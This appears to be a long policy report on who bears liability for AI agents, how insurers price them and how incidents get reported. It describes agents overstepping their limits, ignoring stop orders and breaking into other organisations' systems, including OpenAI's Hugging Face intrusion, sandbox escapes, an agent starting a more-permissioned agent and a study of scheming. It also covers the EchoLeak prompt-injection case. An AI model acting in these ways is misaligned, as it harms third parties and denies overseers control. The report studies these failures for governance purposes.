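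The Ninth Circuit's ruling does not settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. The judges wrote that they were not creating a new legal regime for agents, and they left open claims for negligence and other civil wrongs. If later courts extended the idea that the user is the one acting, developers would gain protection that people in Heyneman's position would lose.

The ruling also depended heavily on how the software worked. A court might rule differently on an agent that ran on its developer's servers and contacted Amazon directly, and WSGR advises companies to avoid such connections. Developers now have a legal reason, largely unrelated to safety, to prefer one design over another.

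California's suit against OpenAI shows that AI agents can give rise to a lawsuit without being publicly released. The state's attorney general sued on 16 November 2026 over an intrusion at Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents carried out during internal testing. The complaint describes about 700 agents attacking for roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of obstructing its investigation.

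California's pending lawsuit may not settle who compensates victims. The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, seeking court orders, repayment of improper gains and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. A ruling could still clarify which safeguards a developer needs while it tests an agent.

In its June 2026 suit, Florida pleads negligence and strict liability against OpenAI more directly (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*). But the suit concerns harm from a chatbot's conversations, so courts would have to adapt even a clear ruling somewhat before applying it to an agent that spends money.

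### Europe's new rules for defective software

The European Union adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024, without waiting for agent cases. It is due to cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly counts software as a product, however the customer gets it, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless.

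Several provisions suit AI agents rather well. Blycha and colleagues point out that a court must consider a product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. Developers remain responsible for defects they introduce through later updates. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Free and open-source software is exempt when its makers supply it outside commercial activity.

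The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data that they did not use professionally. Its main limit is that it does not compensate companies or cover losses that are only financial.

If an agent erased a family's photographs beyond recovery, the family might have a claim under the directive. The directive would not cover Heyneman's sponsorship or a hotel room booked for the wrong week. It also would not cover the deletion of PocketOS's database, because PocketOS is a company and the data were professional. Claims for most of the losses that agents have caused so far would have to be made under ordinary contract or negligence law, which differs between countries. The directive is good evidence that legislators can settle part of the law in advance, but the part they settled covers harms that agents have rarely caused.

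### Cover that insurers never meant to sell

Insurers have provided most cover for AI agents unintentionally. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, explain that insurers' exposure comes mainly from policies for cyber attacks, professional errors and general liability that neither mention AI agents nor exclude them. Insurers call this silent cover, charge nothing extra for it, and often don't know how much of it they have.

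Insurers took on a new risk without deciding to, and few claims prompted them to examine it, which resembles the third camp's account of how standards slip. In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. "Adequate" is a lower standard than "mature", so both findings could be true, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the underwriters were too comfortable.

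*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are now spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most customers haven't checked what their policies still cover. A business that hasn't read its renewal may go on using agents as before, even if its new policy excludes AI.

Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes how cyber insurers have spent years working out what counts as a hack under their policies. Agents have raised the question again, because an agent can delete a database without any break-in, using a password its owner gave it.

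Insurers are introducing new policies to fill the gap. HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, launched one in March 2026. In November the cyber insurer Cowbell launched a separate AI agent liability policy for small and medium-sized firms (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) reported that Harbor, a San Francisco startup that had just raised $10 million, plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk.

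Some cover comes with a technical standard, such as AIUC-1, which was developed by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works. A business can use an AIUC-1 audit to help get its agents insured, and Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers take such audits into account. They also predict that companies could buy agent cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030, if the industry builds the shared tools it needs. That prediction deserves some caution, because Trout's co-authors include staff of insurers and brokers that would sell this cover. Their account of why agents are hard to insure is more persuasive, because it runs against their commercial interest.

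### What 200 quiet policy-years can prove

Suppose an insurer sells 1,200 policies for a new agent, watches them for two months and sees no losses. It has 1,200 × 2/12 = 200 policy-years of experience. If the true loss rate is *r* per policy-year and losses are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* policy-years is about e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when

r = ln(20) / n ≈ 3/n.

If an insurer has seen no losses in 200 policy-years, the 95% upper bound on the yearly loss rate is 3/200, or 1.5%, so it can't rule out that one or two policies in every hundred will produce a loss each year.

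If a typical loss costs $200,000, an annual loss rate of 1.5% means $3,000 in expected claims per policy per year. A rate of 0.1% means $200. Two months without a loss are consistent with both rates, so the insurer could misjudge the premium by a factor of fifteen. One loss in those two months would raise the upper bound on the rate to about 2.4%.

Bringing the bound down to 0.1% would take 3,000 policy-years, or two and a half years with the same 1,200 customers. Few agents stay the same for that long. Suppose the developer replaces the model after the first two months, and the next two months also pass without a claim. If the new model fails as often as the old one, the insurer has 400 useful policy-years and a bound of 0.75%. If the old record is no guide to the new model's failure rate, the insurer has only 200 and the bound is 1.5% again. An insurer that counted the old record at half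 its value would have 300 policy-years and a bound of 1%, but no data to justify that weight.

This is why Trout and colleagues doubt that insurers can enter this market in the usual way, by offering a little cover and expanding it as they gather data on losses. They note that the length of task agents can complete has been doubling about every four months. By the time an insurer has enough claims to price cover for one agent, its customers will be using a more capable one for bigger jobs.

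### Pricing an agent from its log

Underwriters would therefore like evidence of risk before losses occur. Trout and colleagues suggest basing premiums on scores from performance tests and simulated attacks, much as cyber insurers use the results of tests by hired hackers. But faults in the tests would make the premiums inaccurate. For example, cover would be priced too low for an agent that behaves better when it recognises a test.

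Xu and colleagues instead propose to price agents from their action logs. They argue that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a bank, so an insurer should price each combination of customer, task and log. Their software first sorts the logged actions into types such as reading, writing, deleting and paying. It then scores each action on how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late it comes in the job, and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. An action that can be fully reversed scores zero whatever its other scores. The last step combines these scores with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy to estimate the expected claim:

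expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here *p* is the probability of a claim, *v* is how far the loss can be attributed to the agent, and *ρ* is the share the customer keeps. *S* is the size of the loss, *D* the deductible (the first part of any loss, which the customer pays) and *C* the policy's limit. E is the average over possible losses.

Suppose a coding agent works on the live database of an online shop. The chance of a claim on one job is 1 in 1,000, the loss would be $50,000, the deductible is $10,000 and the limit is $100,000. The shop keeps 10% of the risk, and *v* is 0.9. The expected claim is 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.9 × $40,000, or $32.40. On a test copy of the database, the same mistake might cost $500 to repair. That is below the deductible, so the expected claim is zero. The insurer would then add a margin, and a charge based on the average loss in the worst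 5% of cases.

On 25,000 simulated jobs, the method cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. A single price for all customers of the same agent had made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, while financial firms got a subsidy of up to $55,000. But Xu and colleagues could not check their results against real claims, because no completed claim histories for agents exist. They calculated the dollar losses with their own rules, which they also used in setting the price. An expert audit accepted 295 of 300 of the resulting labels, so the rules seem reasonable, but they could still be wrong about how often agents fail.

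In a test on 5,000 real coding runs, the score correctly identified the riskier of two runs only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more complex model using the raw sequence of actions reached about 68%, but an insurer would struggle to explain prices based on it to a customer.

The method also works only for agents with a defined role and limited permissions, because only these produce comparable logs. Xu and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose agent is not insurable by itself. This excludes much of what people now use agents for, unless employers restrict the agents to narrower jobs to get insurance.

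### When every client has the same model

The arithmetic so far assumes that losses are independent. Insurance works because a fire in one house rarely makes a fire in the next town more likely, so an insurer with many customers has fairly predictable costs. But three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. A faulty update from one of them could cause losses for thousands of customers in the same week.

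Xu and colleagues put this into a formula. Suppose that in any year there is a probability *q* of a shared failure. As the number of clients grows, the variance of the average loss per client does not fall to zero. It approaches

q(1 − q) × (average loss in a failure year − average loss in an ordinary year)².

Suppose the chance of a shared failure is 1% a year, and each client loses an average of $1,000 in an ordinary year and $100,000 in a failure year. The average over all years is $1,990 per client. The standard deviation stays near $9,850, about five times the average loss, however many clients the insurer signs up. With 1,200 clients, an insurer that charged only the average loss would collect about $2.4 million a year. One failure year would cost it $120 million, about 50 years of premiums.

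The shared model also makes an early period without claims weaker evidence of safety. Those 1,200 policies gave the insurer 200 years of experience with its customers' separate accidents, but only two months of experience with the model they share. By the 3/n rule, a sixth of a year without a shared failure can't rule out a rate of 18 a year. Nobody would believe a rate that high, but their reasons would have to come from knowledge of the model and its developer rather than from the claims record.

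Insurers can protect themselves by capping their payments, passing some of the risk to reinsurers, or refusing to cover failures that start with the model's provider. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude such failures for now. A customer would then be covered for an agent's isolated mistake, but not for a provider failure that affects every customer's agent at once. For the largest disasters, Trout and colleagues want special arrangements, such as a mutual insurer owned by AI developers or government backing. They cite the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which froze construction projects and grounded aircraft.

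### Does insurance make agents safer?

In principle, an insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can offer lower premiums for good safeguards or refuse customers who have none. Trout and colleagues give two precedents. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, and its product standards spread. Later, the Closed Claims Project studied pooled malpractice claims against American anaesthetists and used the findings to improve practice. Deaths fell sharply, though part of the decline came from better equipment. Both efforts depended on studying losses and changing what people did, as well as paying claims.

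Insurance can also make people less careful because somebody else will pay for their losses, a problem economists call moral hazard. And the companies with the riskiest agents have the most reason to buy cover. Xu and colleagues point out that even an accurate premium only moves a loss from one party to another. On 1,000 real coding runs, they used the log to stop or review risky actions before they happened, which cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. Those losses were again estimates from their own rules. The reduction came from the intervention and would have been the same without insurance.

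*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which a language model made decisions for 300 firms over 300 days. The simulation was run three times with the option of insuring the firms' AI and three times without it. By the end, 84.38% of the firms used AI when they could insure it, compared with 74.97% when they couldn't. An average of 1.33 firms went bankrupt when insurance was available and 4.33 when it wasn't.

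These results concern adoption and solvency in a simulation, not a real market. Yuan and colleagues gave firms with and without insurance the same underlying AI risks and held moral hazard constant, so insurance could not make agents safer or their owners more careless. Total losses may still have been higher with insurance. Firms without it suffered $4.64 million in losses of the kind a policy could cover. Firms with it were left with $3.08 million of such losses after insurers had paid out $4.70 million, which suggests a total of nearly $7.8 million. The insured firms coped better with their losses but probably had more of them, because many more insured than uninsured firms were using AI for most of the 300 days.

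Whether real insurance improves safety will depend on what insurers require and who buys it. A business that deploys an agent can separate its test and live databases, but it can't retrain the model. If developers' contracts keep shifting losses to their customers, insurers will mostly press the customers to be careful, and developers will bear little of the cost.

Insurers could do the most good by carrying lessons between companies. For example, an insurer covering both Replit and Railway would have had a financial reason to warn Railway after Replit's accident, and could have made delayed deletion a condition of cover. To do this across the market, insurers would have to share what they learn from claims. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers would gain little from secrecy, because data about old agents lose their value so quickly. The researchers want a common database of insurers'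 claims and incidents, alongside a legal duty to disclose the most severe failures.

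## Incident reporting for AI agents

After Replit's agent deleted a live database, an insurer could have warned Railway only if someone had recorded why the agent was able to do it. Public accounts of agent failures usually describe the damage in more detail than the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what an incident report would need to contain for others to learn from it.

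Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three classes. System factors are choices made in building the agent that stay the same across jobs, such as its training data, the developer's standing instructions and the harness. Contextual factors are specific to one job, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with planted instructions. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent handled the job, such as overlooking something, misunderstanding it, choosing badly, or carrying out a sound choice wrongly. Ezell and colleagues don't use the term to mean that an agent thinks like a person. A cognitive error usually comes last in the chain, and system and contextual factors help explain it.

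### A hotel room in the wrong week

Suppose the agent booking a hotel in Lyon pays for a room from 9 June, although the organiser had written that the conference had moved to 16 June. Several faults could cause this mistake.

| What went wrong | Class of cause | Record that would show it | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness cut off long emails, so the new date never reached the model | System | Harness logs and the list of recent changes to it | Fix the harness for every customer |
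| The mailbox search timed out and returned only the older message | Contextual | The search tool's output and error codes | Make the agent stop when a search fails |
| The model received both messages but used the older date | Cognitive (understanding) | The model's full input and its written reasoning | Train and test on conflicting messages |
| The model settled on 16 June but typed the wrong date into the form | Cognitive (execution) | The form entries | Compare the form with the plan before paying |

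When an AI agent books a room for the wrong week, the cause may be a fault that affects every customer or a passing problem with one mailbox. The customer ends up with the same useless room in either case. If the incident report records only that the agent booked the wrong week, nobody can tell which of the two happened.

An investigator who wants to rerun the job also needs its settings, including the exact model version and the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. For each tool, Ezell and colleagues want to know what the agent could do with it, what the agent tried to do, and the tool's state before and after, such as the contents of a shopping basket. The model's written reasoning is useful but not conclusive, because it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

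These records would include the woman's private mail. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend a short, redacted report, with the developer keeping the full logs in case an investigator asks for them. When they wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and approved business customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. A traveller who discovers the mistake at the hotel desk two months later might find that the evidence has been deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent handles money or can access a user's accounts.

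### Public databases

Anyone can search the AI Incident Database or the OECD's incident monitor. Both draw heavily on news stories, so they rarely contain logs or settings.

The AI Incident Database entry on the British test of July 2026 names the developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the groups allegedly harmed, and links to four press reports. It also lists "supply chains" and "GitHub repositories" among the AI systems involved. An entry like this helps researchers find the case, but they can't learn from it why Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's project. The institute could investigate the reason because it had the model's records.

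*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting incident reports doesn't reduce risk until someone analyses them, and says this analysis is still at an early stage in AI safety. In one earlier experiment, a researcher used language models to suggest possible causes from incident reports. This might save time, but a model working from a newspaper article can't recover a missing log.

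### Security advisories and three quiet bounties

A security advisory describes a flaw in a product and what its users should do about it. Many advisories include a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker make Copilot reveal private data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public record that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for the user's request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. They also couldn't judge how well the fix worked. The advisory warned customers of the danger but contained little that other developers could learn from.

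Companies do not always publicly disclose flaws in their agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reported that the security researcher Aonan Guan had hijacked coding agents from all three companies and stolen login keys. Anthropic paid him $100, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub paid $500, and Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE number.

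The story comes from an interview Guan gave to The Register in April 2026. He had found the flaws with a team from Johns Hopkins University, so he is a first-hand source for the attacks and the payments, but not for the companies' reasons. He said he knew some users were "pinned to a vulnerable version", meaning they had set their software to keep using an old release. They had to update it themselves, and nobody had told them to.

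Reporting has improved in at least one later case. In August, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) reported that Anthropic had patched a different flaw in Claude Code and given it a CVE number.

### What companies choose to disclose

Developers have logs that outsiders don't, and they decide what to publish. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outside researchers examine the incident. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI limited their review to an 18-day period, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Their report could help other developers understand how the agents behaved, but not how OpenAI had missed it.

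Outsiders have found some failures before the developer disclosed them. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding websites where runaway agents had gathered. The volunteers began looking after Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to share answers to a test.

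Voluntary disclosure also gives companies a reason not to report incidents. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed sandbox escapes. Their competitors may have had better containment or may have kept quiet. Meta disclosed an incident soon afterwards.

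### Who must report, and how fast

The main legal duties apply to the developers or providers of AI systems.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
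| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The same four kinds | 72 hours |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Providers of "high-risk" systems on the EU market | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for the most serious disruptions |
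| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models that have signed it | Serious incidents involving those models | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators then moved to postpone the core rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so few reports are likely under Article 73 before those dates. High-risk systems include those used for hiring and credit scoring, but most coding or travel agents would not qualify.

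The Code of Practice comes closest to what Ezell and colleagues want. As the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises it, a report must include the chain of events, the model's part in them and a root cause analysis. The developer must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires only that an incident report give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million.

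### Failures below the threshold

Three of California's four categories of reportable incident require that harm has already happened. These are death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena found that New York and Illinois define reportable incidents in exactly the same way.

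Almost every agent failure described so far would fall outside these laws. The wrong week in Lyon and the loss of PocketOS's database injured no one and cost far less than $1 billion. When Mythos 5 invented false identities in the British test, it was deceiving a stranger, not its developer. Even the theft of a frontier model's weights would not have to be reported under the first category unless somebody was hurt.

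Failures in internal use must be reported if they meet the same thresholds. A California official told a hearing in August that the intrusion at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, though these describe expected dangers rather than failures. Article 73 doesn't cover near misses or internal tests of systems that are not yet on the market.

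Arnold and Llerena object that the fourth category is circular. A developer has to report an event only after deciding that it involved deception and showed an increased risk of catastrophe, but often only an investigation could establish either. Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on how much the government or the public could learn from an event, and would include thefts and losses of control that cause no harm.

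The state's emergency office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That position is reasonable, since regulators are short of people who can investigate agents, and too many trivial reports could hide the serious ones. Arnold and Llerena suggest longer deadlines for many events, and periodic reports that developers could anonymise and combine. If quick reporting would interfere with containing an incident, developers could send a simple notice first and a fuller report later. Periodic reports would probably keep the volume manageable, though a combined report might leave out details that explain an incident's cause.

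California has started to respond. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI had asked for a stronger SB 53. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight. But SB 53's yearly review covers only who counts as a frontier developer, not what counts as an incident.

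### What the counts leave out

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 agent-related events disclosed since 2022. In 336 of them, an agent based on generative AI took the action, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. The rest were mostly demonstrations by researchers or flaws first reported privately to the developer. Kumar and colleagues warn that the 24% describes their collection, not the danger of using agents. Adding 300 harmless demonstrations by researchers would lower the share to about 13% without making any agent safer.

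Incident databases built from news stories have a different bias. Journalists prefer events that are new, emotional or measurably harmful, so these databases will miss most cases in which an agent ignored an order and the user restored the affected file from a backup. Databases also differ in what they count as one incident. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry based on press coverage of a study that had found nearly 700 incidents.

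That study, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), examined whether "scheming" happens outside experiments. The three researchers, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They looked for posts on the social network X, made between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, in which people shared their own evidence of it.

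The researchers began with 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI together with words suggesting scheming or alarm and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded the obviously irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read each remaining post and its screenshots and scored it from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence that was better explained by misaligned or covert behaviour than by an ordinary error. The researchers then merged duplicates among the 895 posts that scored 5 or more, which left 698 incidents.

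In one incident, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages and ignored repeated commands to stop. In another, an agent that was allowed only to plan changes started a second agent with permission to make them. Nearly three-quarters of the incidents scored 5, and only one scored 8. In that case, a volunteer rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a blog post shaming the volunteer. Most of the harm was limited or reversible, but one agent controlling a cryptocurrency fund gave away tokens worth about $270,000.

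Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the initial filter rose only by a factor of 1.7. More talk about scheming therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole increase. But developers released several more capable agents in those months, and nobody knows how many jobs agents did. If that number also rose fivefold, each job was no riskier than before. Users may also have become better at recording evidence.

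The researchers checked the scoring on 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude's agreement with the human reviewers was 0.77, and the two humans' agreement with each other was 0.70. This suggests that Claude read the posts much as an expert would, but it doesn't show that the posts were true or that the agents were scheming. The study's examples of harm include the Amazon outage involving Kiro, which Amazon blamed on a user's misconfigured access. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that poor understanding of instructions could explain many of the more serious cases.

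The study is good evidence that behaviour seen in laboratories also occurs in live use, which no further laboratory test could have shown. It also found a few models that mistook real conversations for tests. The AI Incident Database had recorded only a small fraction of the study's cases. But the study is hardly better than the press as a measure of how often agents misbehave, because it relies on screenshots that people post, and people at banks and hospitals can rarely post theirs.

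### What makes pilots report near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's. Railway's customers were in a similar position to TWA's pilots when Replit fixed its own product in 2025.

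The American aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. NASA removes identifying details, warns whoever can correct a hazard, and publishes the lessons in a newsletter and a searchable database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

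AI reporting has only parts of this arrangement. SB 53 protects employees who reveal that their company is creating a catastrophic danger, but not a company that reports its own near miss. An engineer who admits giving an agent too much access may still be blamed for it. Uncertainty about liability further discourages reporting, since a candid account of a failure could help someone sue.

The recipient of incident reports is not fully neutral. In California, the emergency office receives the reports and the attorney general seeks penalties in court, but the law lets either share the reports with other parts of government. The volunteer databases are independent, but they can't offer legal protection or store confidential logs securely. Insurers need data on losses, but they would be awkward recipients because they could raise the customer's premium.

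Publishing lessons is the least developed part of incident reporting. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but from January 2027 the state's emergency office must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. The office may have no incidents to include if the reporting thresholds don't change.

NASA's aviation incident reporting system works because a single report can reveal a hazard that other crews will face. It can't measure how common mistakes are, because pilots choose what to report. AI agents could provide better evidence than pilots' memories because their actions can be logged as they happen, but so far no neutral body collects those logs from different developers.

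## Whether small failures have worked as warnings

Even a neutral body with every developer's logs could only tell people how AI agents had failed, and somebody would still have to act. Many people who worry about AI hope for a warning shot, a failure short of catastrophe that leads people to act against a larger danger. At least half a dozen failures between November 2025 and September 2026 could have served as one. Most drew little reaction, but one led to a pause in training, a subpoena and a lawsuit.

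### The charge of circularity

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that the term is circular. He calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", so people who promise to worry once they see one have only promised to be convinced by whatever convinces them. People can disagree about whether the same failure is a warning or a minor bug that needs a patch.

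Branwen's main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Sydney couldn't carry out its threats, so people laughed at them, set them to music and got used to them. Branwen expects other early warnings to look just as amateurish, because a weak system that tries to deceive someone will usually do it badly. He compares dismissing such warnings to hearing about the many nuclear near misses of the Cold War and concluding that the danger was never serious. Danger came to seem normal at NASA in the same way.

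The definition stops being circular if one first describes the event without mentioning the reaction, then asks who changed their behavior because of it. The second step requires evidence about people's reasons, which is much harder to find than a list of dates.

### Why some events might land

Some people who want governments to halt the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, have tried to set out beforehand what a successful warning would need. They list eight conditions:

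- likely: an event of this kind will plausibly happen
- timely: it comes early enough for people to prevent the larger danger
- visceral: it makes a strong impression
- sudden: people experience a single moment, not a slow drift
- unexpected: it surprises the people who need to change their minds
- attributed: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right
- backlash: it turns people against further AI development
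- response ready: a workable policy already exists, with advocates in a position to push it

Great harm alone doesn't meet these conditions. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. If someone used AI to create one, investigators might never prove it, just as they still haven't settled where COVID-19 came from. The public might also want more AI afterwards, to help with the medical response. The people who drew up the list therefore think there may never be a warning that brings an adequate response, and that governments should act without one. But the response they have in mind is demanding, and an event that fails to halt AI development might still lead companies to test their agents better.

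*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, puts more weight on presentation. It suggests that an event works as a warning partly because someone with authority says that it matters. A good story also helps, and technical openness may too. This explanation has a practical advantage, because people can change how they announce an incident more easily than how frightening it is.

A more hopeful view is that no disaster is needed. Concern about AI has grown for years without one, and job losses could create political pressure by themselves. Politicians who understood that AI might kill them too would presumably take it as seriously as a possible war. Supporters of this view point out that governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. But the American government first used that knowledge to build the bomb, so understanding a danger early can start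 a race as easily as prevent one.

### Nine months of candidates

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude Code to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several successful cyber operations. The news made front pages, but the main response in Washington was a congressional hearing, apparently the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, which also covered quantum and cloud computing.

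A more harmful case got less attention. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and election authorities. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence. In May the security firm Dragos reported that Claude had also done most of the technical work in a breach of a large Mexican water utility. Claude had identified the systems that run physical equipment as a target, although the attackers had not set out to reach them.

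Two other cases were closer to what happened in July. In April, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped from a test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to. On 1 July, the security firm Sysdig described what it believed to be the first ransomware attacker to run on AI from start to finish.

Later that month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The intrusion prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three cases of its models entering other organisations' systems. It later reported a fourth. Meta disclosed a case of its own on 6 August. The British test in which Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project took place the same summer.

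| Event | Harm | Who disclosed it | First notable response | Delay after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code campaign, reported November 2025 | Several successful intrusions | Anthropic | A House hearing on three subjects | Weeks |
| Mexican breaches, December 2025 to February 2026 | Hundreds of millions of stolen records | Security firms | Little by August | No clear response to date |
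| Mythos Preview's escape, reported April 2026 | Unrequested posts on public pages | Anthropic, in a 244-page document | Little by August | No clear response to date |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Stolen credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | A letter from a House subcommittee | 10 days after OpenAI's statement |
| Anthropic's first three cases, reported by early August 2026 | Unauthorised access to other organisations' systems | Anthropic | A letter from 22 House members | Under three weeks |

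The table shows no sign that greater harm brought a faster response. But the judgement that officials mostly ignored the earlier cases comes largely from *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, which was arguing for that conclusion. Mexican agencies may have repaired their systems, and police may have opened investigations, without American commentators hearing about it.

### Eight weeks of signs at OpenAI

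OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of how well they could find and exploit software flaws. The company ran the test with some safeguards off to measure the agents' full ability. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes several earlier signs.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The people who led the response in July still did not know how much this mattered |
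| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity caused an outage, and responders found that an internal service had been taken over | Rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
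| 19–20 July | Another security alert | Stopped the test and connected it to the attack |

About eight weeks passed between the first sign and the discovery. As with NASA's O-rings, people noticed the signs, treated each as a local problem and carried on. On 27 June the staff even knew that the agents were using a message board to move around the network.

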